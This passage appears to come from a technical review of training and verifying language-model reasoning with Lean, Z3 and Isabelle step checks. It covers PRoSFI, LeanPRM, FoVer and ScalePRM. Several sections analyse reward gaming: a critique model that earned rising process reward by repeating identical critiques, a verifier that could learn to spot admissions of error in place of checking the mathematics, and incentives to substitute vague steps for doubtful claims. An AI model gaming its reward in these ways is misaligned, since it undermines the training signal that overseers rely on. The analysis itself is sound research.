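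The outcome reward produced sound reasoning far more often on these puzzles than on ProverQA. PRoSFI still raised the rate of sound reasoning by 21 to 35 points, with the larger gains on puzzles with six or more people. The outcome-trained model reasoned soundly less often as the number of people rose, even though guessing became harder, so guessing can't be the whole explanation.

### What the judge could hide

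The soundness figures depend on GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. It was not used in training, so the trained model could not learn the judge's weaknesses, which makes the figures more trustworthy than a rising reward would be. But there is little evidence that the judge is accurate.

Chen and colleagues checked the judge's verdicts by hand on ten solutions from each method. For the outcome-trained model, they agreed with all ten verdicts and found errors in nine of the solutions. For PRoSFI, they found invalid deductions in five solutions, no faults in three, and minor faults in two (a superfluous premise and a misnamed rule), where they thought the judge was too strict. The judge therefore seems to have accepted only three of the ten. If these were random solutions from the hard set, where it accepted 76%, it would accept three or fewer less than 1% of the time. They may instead have come from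 the extra set or from a selection of rejected solutions. In either case, twenty solutions are too few to measure the judge's error rate.

The judge's verdicts might also depend on how the reasoning is written. PRoSFI teaches the model to number its steps, cite premises by label and name the rules it uses. Reasoning in this form is easier to follow, so a judge may be more likely to accept it, or better at finding errors in it. Either effect would bias the comparison with ordinary prose.

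A larger problem is that the two models differed in more than their rewards. The PRoSFI prompt gives every premise in words and in formal notation. Chen and colleagues describe the outcome-trained model's prompt as formal too, but the one they print contains only prose. The PRoSFI model also has to write the structured records. Some of the 54-point gain in soundness could therefore come from the format. Isolating the effect of the step checks would require a third model that gets the PRoSFI prompt and writes the records but is rewarded only for its answer.

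They also report that passing every check correlates much better with soundness than having the right answer does. This is partly due to arithmetic. When 93.0% of solutions are right and 76.1% are both right and valid, the correlation between a right answer and soundness is fixed at about 0.49, so a right answer could not be a strong predictor.

### Asking the model for Lean directly

Chen and colleagues also tested their original plan, in which the model writes complete Lean proofs itself, with the same rewards. On the hard set, 13.77% of solutions earned the full reward, and on the extra set, 4.35% did. The proofs that compiled typically consisted of a single tactic, such as one call to `simp`.

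Such a proof checks only the final answer, so the full reward works like an outcome reward plus a test of the model's Lean syntax.

| Percentage of solutions | Right, hard | Sound, hard | Right, extra | Sound, extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 91.3 | 22.0 | 87.0 | 11.9 |
| Complete Lean proofs | 92.3 | 33.1 | 83.2 | 10.4 |

Chen and colleagues write that accuracy and soundness both fell compared with the outcome reward, but their results show this only for the extra set. On the hard set, accuracy rose by one point and soundness by eleven.

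The eleven-point improvement is a reason to take the missing comparison seriously. Few solutions passed the Lean check, yet the reasoning improved, so the request for formal output alone may have made the model more careful. But the improvement didn't carry over to harder problems and is much smaller than PRoSFI's, so formal writing alone is unlikely to explain PRoSFI's result.

PRoSFI succeeded where complete proofs failed because the model has less to do. A prover finds the proofs, and the problem comes with its formal premises. The model doesn't have to decide how to represent "stands up for her principles", because the prompt supplies a predicate with that name, and the model only has to combine the predicates it is given. In ordinary mathematics, a translator would have to produce the premises from the problem's wording, and can turn "60% off" into the wrong equation. So PRoSFI shows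 that a small model can learn to write checkable steps after someone else has done the hardest translation.

### Checks in the middle of the reasoning

PRoSFI checks a solution only when it is complete. In *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to run checks as they reason. The model writes some reasoning and then a short Python program, which a sandbox runs. The output is added to the model's text, and the model continues from there, revising its reasoning if the check refuted it. It can do this up to four times. The programs use Z3 for logic and SymPy for calculations, so no Lean kernel checks the results.

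In the paper's opening example, Alice scores higher than Bob, Charlie scores lower than Alice, and Diana scores higher than Charlie. When asked whether Bob or Diana scores higher, a model reasoning in prose answers Diana, but these facts don't determine who scored higher. If Alice has 4 points, Bob 3, Diana 2 and Charlie 1, all three conditions hold and Bob scores higher than Diana. Z3 can find such a counterexample, and the model can then correct its answer.

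Cao and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on 14,117 worked examples. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the original solutions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 inserted the programs and predicted their output. If the prediction was only slightly off, a language model rewrote the prose to match the real output. The researchers dropped examples with larger mismatches. They then trained the models on 3,525 difficult problems using reinforcement learning with GRPO.

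The reward for a well-formed solution starts at 1, with small deductions for invented tags and too many tool calls. A right answer adds 3, minus a small penalty if its length differs from the reference answer's, and a wrong answer subtracts 3. Malformed solutions get −6 or −8. The published reward has no term for errors in the intermediate steps, although Cao and colleagues describe their method as penalizing them. If a check refutes a step but the model still reaches the right answer, the solution earns as much as one without the mistake. The checks affect training only because the model reads their results, and solutions that use them well are more often right.

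The tests used two benchmarks each in logic (KOR-Bench and BBH), mathematics (MATH-500 and AIME 2024) and science (GPQA-Diamond and TheoremQA, which also covers finance). The results reported here are for the 7-billion-parameter model. SimpleTIR, a rival model, also runs Python but mainly to calculate.

| Percentage correct | KOR-Bench | BBH | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | TheoremQA | Average |
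|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.2 | 41.9 | 60.2 | 6.5 | 29.3 | 29.1 | 30.0 |
| Prose, fine-tuning | 30.4 | 55.9 | 56.6 | 8.5 | 27.3 | 39.1 | 36.3 |
| Prose, fine-tuning and RL | 35.7 | 55.4 | 54.4 | 4.8 | 30.3 | 41.2 | 37.0 |
| Checks, fine-tuning | 48.0 | 68.5 | 77.2 | 20.0 | 32.3 | 53.0 | 49.8 |
| Checks, RL only | 48.0 | 55.0 | 71.0 | 10.2 | 22.7 | 49.1 | 42.7 |
| Checks, fine-tuning and RL | 51.0 | 70.0 | 78.6 | 20.8 | 35.4 | 55.7 | 51.9 |
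| SimpleTIR | 37.0 | 62.0 | 82.6 | 41.0 | 22.7 | 51.1 | 49.4 |

The gains over the best earlier models given in the abstract, 10.4% for this size and 14.2% for the 14-billion-parameter version, are relative. The first compares 51.9 with 47.0, the average of the best model that reasons only in prose, but SimpleTIR is only 2.5 points below 51.9. The second compares 58.6 with 51.3, and none of the rival models at that size runs code.

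Nearly all of the improvement comes from the fine-tuning examples, since reinforcement learning after fine-tuning adds only 2.1 points. Reinforcement learning without the examples reached 42.7, well above the untrained model but nine points below the full method.

It is harder to tell how much of the gain comes from checking. The prose-only models were trained on the same problems but couldn't run programs, so the comparison also measures the benefit of running programs. They were also weak baselines, because fine-tuning on prose lowered the model's MATH-500 score. SimpleTIR, which can run programs, scores far lower than the model trained on step checks on the logic benchmarks but much higher in mathematics, with twice the score on AIME 2024. This fits the idea that formal checks are most useful for logical deduction, but SimpleTIR was also trained on different data.

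An early version of the method required the model to state after every block of reasoning whether a program had proved or disproved it. The model did worse at mathematics because it stopped calculating sums and instead asked Z3 to confirm them. In one failure, the model had to find the smallest perfect cube that is the sum of three consecutive whole numbers, which is $27 = 8 + 9 + 10$. It arrived at 81, which isn't a cube, and wrote a program that tested an irrelevant equation. The program printed "DISPROVED", but the model explained the result away and answered 81. Cao and colleagues then let the model decide when to check, and its mathematics scores improved substantially without its logic scores falling.

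Cao and colleagues also offer evidence that the reasoning became sounder during training. Another language model classified the results of the checks, and the share it labeled "satisfiable" rose from 14.7% at update 20 to 17.0% at update 60. This change is small and hard to interpret. To prove a claim with Z3, one usually asks for a counterexample, and the claim holds if the request is *un*satisfiable. They use Z3 this way in one of their examples, the puzzle about Bob and Diana, where a satisfiable result would mean that the model was wrong.

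### A proposal for Lean rewards

A reward for each step from Lean's kernel does appear in *Conflict-Aware Fusion*, under the name RLVF-Lean (RLVF stands for reinforcement learning from verification feedback). The idea is to translate a model's chain of thought into Lean tactics and give step $t$ the reward

$$r_t = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if Lean accepts the steps up to and including } t \\ -1 & \text{if the tactic fails or introduces an inconsistency} \\ 0 & \text{if the reasoning is incomplete.} \end{cases}$$

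Lean has to accept everything up to step $t$, so one failed step would presumably make all later steps fail too, as in Kim and Yun's first-error propagation. Adding up these rewards would also encourage the model to pad its reasoning with extra steps.

*Conflict-Aware Fusion* lists training with RLVF-Lean as future work. Its models were trained with a simpler program that derives the right answer from a puzzle's rules and gives $+1$ or $-1$ for the final answer. The Lean part has had two small tests. In the first, Lean gave the expected verdict on eight short handwritten proofs, taking 0.36 seconds for each. In the second, the comparison with closed-world labels on 187 questions, Lean did well only on the "true" ones. For that comparison, a rule-based program translated the puzzles' facts, rules and questions and generated the proofs. The result doesn't show how well Lean could judge a model's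 chain of thought, because none was tested.

### The experiment that seems to be missing

A brief search of preprints in October 2026 found no training run that gives Lean-based credit to individual steps of ordinary mathematical prose. The search was too limited to rule one out, but the closest experiments each meet only some of these conditions. Kim and Yun give credit to individual steps, but their model writes formal proofs. Chen and colleagues' model reasons in prose, but they use logic problems and reward whole solutions, as Ali and colleagues do in SPRING. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues use Lean to label the steps of mathematical proofs in prose, but they use these labels to train a verifier. They train one model to solve problems and reward its final answers.

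PRoSFI's reward would be hard to apply to ordinary mathematics as it stands, because it depends on correct solutions passing every check. That is realistic when each step is a small inference from formal premises, but most of the correct grade-school solutions in StepProof's test had at least one failed step. Under PRoSFI's rule, a sound solution with a failed step would earn 0.3, the same as a solution that reaches the right answer through two mistakes that cancel out.

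## Using Lean to train a verifier that reads prose

Researchers can also use Lean only before a reasoning model starts training. They run it once over a collection of proofs, record which steps pass, and train a language model, called a verifier, to predict the results from the prose alone. The verifier can then judge new solutions without translating them into Lean. This saves a lot of computation, because the verifier reads each solution once and labels all its steps. It can also judge steps that Lean can't express, such as an appeal to a diagram. But its judgments are predictions, so it may accept a wrong step even when the step's meaning is clear.

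### How *LeanPRM* gets its labels

For *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues started from about 17,800 theorems that already had formal statements in public collections, so nobody had to translate the problems. Claude wrote each proof as numbered sentences, each paired with a line of Lean, without seeing Lean's response. With that feedback, it would have repaired its mistakes or given up, and the dataset would have lost the genuine errors a verifier needs to learn from. The researchers always prompted Claude for a real proof and never for a deliberate mistake.

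In one of the training examples, the task is to show that for every exponent $k \ge 2$ and every bound $N$, some $n > N$ divides the sum of the $k$-th powers of its divisors. Claude tries $n = 1$, which can't work for every $N$. Shortened, the steps and their labels are:

| Step | Label |
|---|---|
| 1. Fix a bound $N$. | correct |
| 2. Try $n = 1$. | correct |
| 3. It remains to show that $1 > N$ and that 1 divides the sum. | correct |
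| 4. Show that $1 > N$. | incorrect |
| 5. The only divisor of 1 is 1, so the sum is 1, which 1 divides. | incorrect |

Step 5 is true, but *LeanPRM* labels every step after the first failure "incorrect". The actual mistake is the choice of $n = 1$ in step 2, but choosing a candidate is legal in Lean, so the failure shows up only in step 4.

In the full text, step 4 includes the admission that it is "the weak point of this attempted construction". A verifier could learn to look for such admissions instead of checking the mathematics. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues removed incorrect proofs whose first failing step contained phrases such as "unjustified" or "does not follow", but a list of phrases can't cover every such admission.

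Lean may also reject a sound step. Another proof uses the fact that $x - y$ divides $x^m - y^m$, but the Lean line cites Mathlib's version of this fact in a form that the installed copy doesn't accept. To catch such cases, a second model call reads the proof and any error message from Lean. If the proof compiled, the model checks that the prose and the Lean code agree. If it failed, the model either classifies the failure as an error in the reasoning or tries once to repair the syntax without changing the mathematics. The model discards proofs with ill-posed statements and proofs whose prose and Lean code disagree.

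The second model also assigns each error to one of ten classes. Six are mathematical, such as an unjustified assumption, a wrong inequality bound or a missing case. The other four concern the formalization, such as asking a tactic to prove something it can't. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues dropped the 2,373 proofs whose first error was in one of these four classes, which were 35.8% of the incorrect proofs. That left 6,370 correct and 4,264 incorrect proofs with 152,005 labeled steps.

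Two quirks of the data could mislead a verifier. First, most of the incorrect proofs come from a collection of hard competition problems, and most of the correct ones come from a different collection. A verifier that used only the source would classify 84% of the proofs in these two collections correctly. The training program reduces this problem by repeating correct or incorrect proofs, whichever are rarer in each source, until both are equally common. Second, the Lean code in 605 proofs contains the placeholder `sorry`, its synonym `admit`, or `native_decide`, a tactic that isn't a placeholder. If a `sorry` comes before the first failure, its step is labeled "correct" without a proof.

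### What the audits found

Before removing the four formalization classes, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 read 100 proofs without seeing the labels and name the first incorrect step, if any. It gave a usable answer for 99:

| Label in *LeanPRM* | Proofs | Judge found an error | Judge found no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 52 | 1 | 51 |
| Incorrect | 47 | 27 | 20 |

The judge agreed with 98% of the "correct" labels but only 57% of the "incorrect" ones. As in the earlier constructed example, a pass was strong evidence but a failure was weak evidence. These failures remained after an attempt to repair the syntax, so a raw Lean error would be even weaker evidence. However, the judge is from the same family as the model that wrote the proofs and may overlook the same mistakes.

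A second audit looked at 30 flagged steps from each of six error classes. The judge counted a step as sound if it was true and adequately justified:

| Class of the first error | Sound, out of 30 | Share of incorrect proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rewrite direction (formal) | 28 | 2.7% |
| Theorem misapplication (formal) | 26 | 9.2% |
| Other (formal) | 26 | 9.5% |
| Automation misuse (formal) | 23 | 13.4% |
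| Unjustified assumption (mathematical) | 13 | 21.3% |
| Invalid inequality bound (mathematical) | 13 | 11.3% |

The judge rated 77% to 93% of the steps in the formal classes as sound, so the final dataset excludes those classes. It also rated 43% of the steps in the two largest mathematical classes as sound, but the dataset keeps these classes, which make up about half of the remaining incorrect proofs. If the judge's ratings are correct, at least 22% of the remaining incorrect proofs have a sound step marked as their first error, even if the four unaudited classes contain no bad labels. The figure rises to 43% if those classes are mislabeled as often as the audited ones. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think most of these steps are correct but failed in Lean for formal reasons, and that the second model misclassified them.

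One of their printed examples seems to be such a case. The theorem says that among any 1985 distinct natural numbers whose prime factors are all less than 26, there are four whose product is a perfect fourth power. There are nine primes less than 26, so there are 512 possible patterns of odd and even exponents in a number's prime factorization. The product of two numbers with the same pattern is a perfect square. The flagged step argues by induction that $n$ such numbers contain at least $(n - 512)/2$ separate pairs with matching patterns.

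The paper classes this as an unjustified assumption, but the induction appears to be sound. As long as more than 512 numbers remain, two of them share a pattern, so one can set them aside and continue. The corresponding Lean line is stronger because it identifies each pair by the square root of its product, which requires all the roots to be different. The pairs (1, 16) and (2, 8), for example, both have the root 4. The prose first makes this mistake in the next step, where Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol first flag an error. The paper counts their answers as wrong and presents the proof as a success for a *LeanPRM* verifier that flagged the earlier step.

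### Training the verifier

The verifiers are Qwen3 models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each reads a theorem and its numbered prose steps, reasons about them, labels every step and gives an overall verdict. Training uses GRPO with eight responses per proof. The reward measures agreement with the labels in *LeanPRM*:

$$r = 0.7\,S + 0.3\,V$$

Here $V$ is 1 if the verifier's overall verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. The step score $S$ depends on the proof. For a flawless proof, $S$ is 1 if the verifier accepts all the steps and 0 if it rejects any. For a flawed proof, $S = R_c R_i$, where $R_c$ is the share of the correct steps that the verifier labels correct, and $R_i$ is the share of the incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. Consider a six-step proof whose last two steps are incorrect:

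| Steps the verifier labels incorrect | $R_c$ | $R_i$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.65 |
| 5 and 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 3/4 | 1 | 0.825 |
| All six | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |

The paper's worked example gives $0.7 \cdot 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65$. Multiplying $R_c$ by $R_i$ keeps a verifier from scoring well by giving every step the same label. If the verifier marks even one step of a correct proof as incorrect, the reward falls to zero, because the overall verdict must then be "incorrect" too.

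### Results against human labels

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on PRM800K's human labels, with the same method and number of updates. A third model learned to solve problems and got its reward for right final answers. In the results below, the last row is a commercial model that only received instructions:

| | LeanPRM-Bench | Hard2Verify | ProcessBench | PRMBench | IMO-GradingBench |
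|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.2 | 37.1 | 74.3 | 42.5 | 53.8 |
| Trained on PRM800K | 60.3 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 43.3 | 57.0 |
| Trained to solve problems | 48.3 | 33.6 | 71.2 | 41.5 | 52.4 |
| Trained on *LeanPRM* | 74.7 | 72.8 | 74.9 | 47.4 | 66.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78.3 | 86.0 | 84.7 | 48.6 | 85.4 |

The columns use different measures. LeanPRM-Bench, a set of 200 proofs kept out of training, gives credit for a proof only if every step label matches. PRMBench measures how often a verifier finds the first error. Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench average the accuracy on correct and incorrect proofs, so random guessing scores about 50, but malformed answers count as wrong and can push a score lower.

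Training on *LeanPRM* beat training on PRM800K by 4 to 10 points on three of the four external benchmarks. Learning to solve problems didn't help. The external benchmarks are better evidence than the 14-point lead on LeanPRM-Bench, because that benchmark was made with the same pipeline and Claude models as the training data.

LeanPRM-Bench probably has the same label noise. If between 22 and 43 of its 100 incorrect proofs have a sound step marked as the first error, a reader who made no mistakes would match the labels on 78% to 89% of the benchmark. Claude Opus 5, the best of the four commercial models tested, scored 80.3%. All four failed to match the labels on the same 26 proofs, and some of those labels depend on *LeanPRM*'s conventions. One of these proofs stops after its nineteenth step, which defines a symbol. The benchmark marks that harmless definition as incorrect because the argument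 stops there, while the commercial models accept all nineteen steps.

The larger, 8-billion-parameter verifier gained less from the data than the smaller one. The two scored about the same on LeanPRM-Bench, and training hardly changed the larger model's scores on ProcessBench and PRMBench.

In a test of proof selection, the Lean-trained verifier read 16 proofs for each of 30 olympiad problems and chose at random among those it accepted. Human graders had marked its choice correct 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice and 33.2% for the verifier trained on PRM800K. The advantage over a random choice is about one more problem solved out of 30. The PRM800K verifier accepted about 79% of all proofs, although only 30% were correct, so its choices were nearly random.

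The improvement is smaller than expected from the verifier's score of 66.4 on IMO-GradingBench. With that score and 30% of proofs correct, at least 39% of the proofs it accepts must be correct. Perhaps nearly all the proofs of some problems were correct, or nearly all were incorrect, so choosing among them made little difference. The verifier may also be better at recognizing hard problems than at comparing proofs of the same problem.

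It is also unclear how much of the verifier's improvement is due to Lean. *LeanPRM* contains full proofs, whereas PRM800K contains solutions to problems with short answers, so the *LeanPRM* verifier may have done better because it trained on proofs. Separating the two effects would require training another verifier on the same proofs with labels from a language model, a comparison that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues say is missing. They also caution that all the negative examples are Claude's own mistakes, which may cover too narrow a range of errors.

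### True but unjustified steps

ProcessBench is the only benchmark on which the human labels did better, by 8.1 points. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) collected 3,400 solutions by twelve open models, and experts with doctoral-level training marked the earliest error in each. Three experts had to agree, and a solution was dropped if no three out of five did, which happened to about 30% of them. The benchmark's F1 score is the harmonic mean of the accuracies on flawed and flawless solutions, so a verifier can't score well by accepting or rejecting everything.

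The same annotations show how often an outcome reward would give full credit to a flawed solution. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the experts found errors in 3.5% for grade-school problems, 18.8% for MATH problems, and 32.2% and 51.8% for two sets of olympiad-level problems. The models that wrote the solutions date from 2024, and newer ones may make fewer such errors on the same problems.

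ProcessBench's expert annotators were instructed to count a missing justification as an error only if it affected the solution's validity. *LeanPRM* is stricter. Suppose a proof states without justification that every square leaves remainder 0 or 1 on division by 4. A ProcessBench annotator would probably accept this because it is true, but *LeanPRM* may count it as an unjustified assumption if the paired Lean line doesn't prove it. A verifier trained on such labels would then flag an earlier step than the annotators did, or flag a solution they had accepted.

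Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think this difference explains most of the gap on ProcessBench, but they haven't tested it directly. In a longer training run, the number of flags placed before the annotated error rose from 158 to 236 and then to 379. That fits their explanation, but the training data also changed during the run, and an early flag may be a false alarm. People would have to read the early flags to find out. PRM800K also has an advantage because its solutions resemble those in ProcessBench.

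For a training reward, the better convention depends on the task. A step without a reason is a defect in a proof, but when the task is to find a number, penalizing every true statement that lacks a proof would mostly make the solutions longer.

### *FoVer*: learning from formal problems

In *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) leave prose out of most of the training data. In their method, *FoVer*, language models solve problems written in formal notation, and a formal tool labels each step. They then train a process reward model on these symbolic steps and test whether it can also judge ordinary prose.

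The dataset has 40,000 steps, half of them incorrect. Z3 labeled the steps for 20,000 logic examples, and Isabelle did so for 20,000 examples from proofs about grade-school word problems. To test one step in Isabelle, Kamoi and colleagues replaced the proofs of all the other steps with `sorry`, which makes Isabelle accept those steps without proof. A step that follows from an earlier mistake can therefore still be labeled "correct", unlike in *LeanPRM*. Isabelle needs about three seconds per step, and neither tool needs a GPU.

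Kamoi and colleagues, whose paper appeared in the Findings of the ACL in July 2026, tested two models on twelve benchmarks. Each model scored seven solutions to a problem by their worst step and picked the solution with the highest score. The table gives the average accuracy of the chosen solutions in each group of benchmarks:

| Percentage correct | Logic | Mathematics | Language inference | General knowledge | BBH |
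|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 48.9 | 53.0 | 47.8 | 56.8 | 74.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, *FoVer* | 50.6 | 54.7 | 55.6 | 54.8 | 80.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, before training | 54.2 | 64.8 | 58.4 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, *FoVer* | 56.6 | 66.2 | 58.4 | 60.4 | 70.7 |

Eight of the ten averages went up, though most by less than three points. The largest gains, for Llama, were in language inference (whether one sentence follows from another) and on reasoning tasks from BBH, such as word sorting. These tasks look nothing like the training data. Training also made the models better at finding errors in ProcessBench. The chance that a randomly chosen correct step scores higher than an incorrect one rose from 67.4% to 77.3% for Llama and from 75.9% to 85.8% for Qwen.

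Kamoi and colleagues attribute the transfer to the verifier giving the same kind of output, "correct" or "incorrect", for both symbolic and prose input. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) reports a similar transfer from formal planning problems. Adding about a million steps from these problems to existing training sets improves results in mathematics and other subjects.

In logic and mathematics, the selection tests compare *FoVer* only with untrained models, so they don't show whether formal labels are better than human or sampled ones. On the other six benchmarks, both *FoVer* models beat existing process reward models on average in language inference and BBH, but not in general knowledge. The existing models were trained on mathematics or code, so these tasks were as new to them as to *FoVer*.

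Formal labels can also make a verifier too strict. One solution rounds the bound $x < 245/45 = 5.444\dots$ to $x < 5.44$, which does not affect the answer because $x$ is a whole number. *FoVer*'s Llama model nevertheless gives the step a score of 0.68, down from 1.00 before training. The lowest-scoring step determines the score of the whole solution, so one harmless approximation may lead the model to reject a good solution.

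### A learned verifier as a training reward

Neither group has used its verifier to train a model that solves problems. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suggest this as future work, and Kamoi and colleagues tested *FoVer* only for selecting solutions and finding errors.

*ScalePRM*, which shares an author with *LeanPRM*, describes such an experiment with a verifier trained on a language model's labels. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks when the verifier supplied the reward, compared with 43.9% when the reward came from checking answers against a reference. Training with the verifier gave higher scores on all six, although the 3.3-point lead on each of the two AIME sets is one problem out of 30. The verifier labels every step, but the reward is its overall verdict on the solution, so this is another case in which steps are checked but not rewarded individually. The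 verifier also has twice as many parameters as the model being trained, which may account for some of the gain.

The two versions of this verifier show that a higher benchmark score doesn't guarantee a better reward. The version that only labels steps scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, while the one that also explains each label scored 65.7. But as training rewards, the version with explanations led to 47.4% and the labels-only version to 44.1%. *LeanPRM*'s better benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence that it would train a better reasoner than PRM800K.

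Training can also make a verifier's occasional mistakes common. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes this happening to a model that learned to write critiques and received a process reward when they resembled human ones. Late in training, the process reward rose while the outcome reward fell, because the model had started repeating identical critiques. The remedy was to have the program that measured similarity check for repetition first.

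*FoVer* instructs the verifier to label a step "correct" if it is a general statement or a transition without any reasoning. If the worst step determines the reward, a reasoner trained with *FoVer* could also raise its reward by replacing a doubtful claim with such a step, though not by adding one. A Lean-based reward creates the same incentive to be vague when it counts unformalized steps as successes.

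*LeanPRM* also has a gap in its coverage. Its verifier can read a geometry proof, but its training theorems come mostly from algebra, inequalities and number theory, and all of them have formal statements. The verifier has had few or no labeled examples of the steps that Lean handles worst, so its accuracy on those steps depends on how well it generalizes.

The verifier can also miss errors that Lean would catch immediately. One proof in LeanPRM-Bench contains an algebraic identity with a wrong coefficient. Lean's `ring` tactic, all four commercial models and the PRM800K verifier reject it, but a *LeanPRM* verifier with extra training accepts the whole proof. If such a verifier supplied the reward, training would not discourage a reasoner from producing false identities of this kind.

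These mistakes matter most on hard problems. Consider a hypothetical verifier that accepts 90% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. If a model solves a problem correctly 1% of the time, then out of 10,000 attempts the verifier accepts 90 correct solutions and 495 wrong ones, so about 85% of the rewarded solutions are wrong. Checking a sample of the accepted steps in Lean could reveal some of these errors during training, but only in steps that Lean can express.
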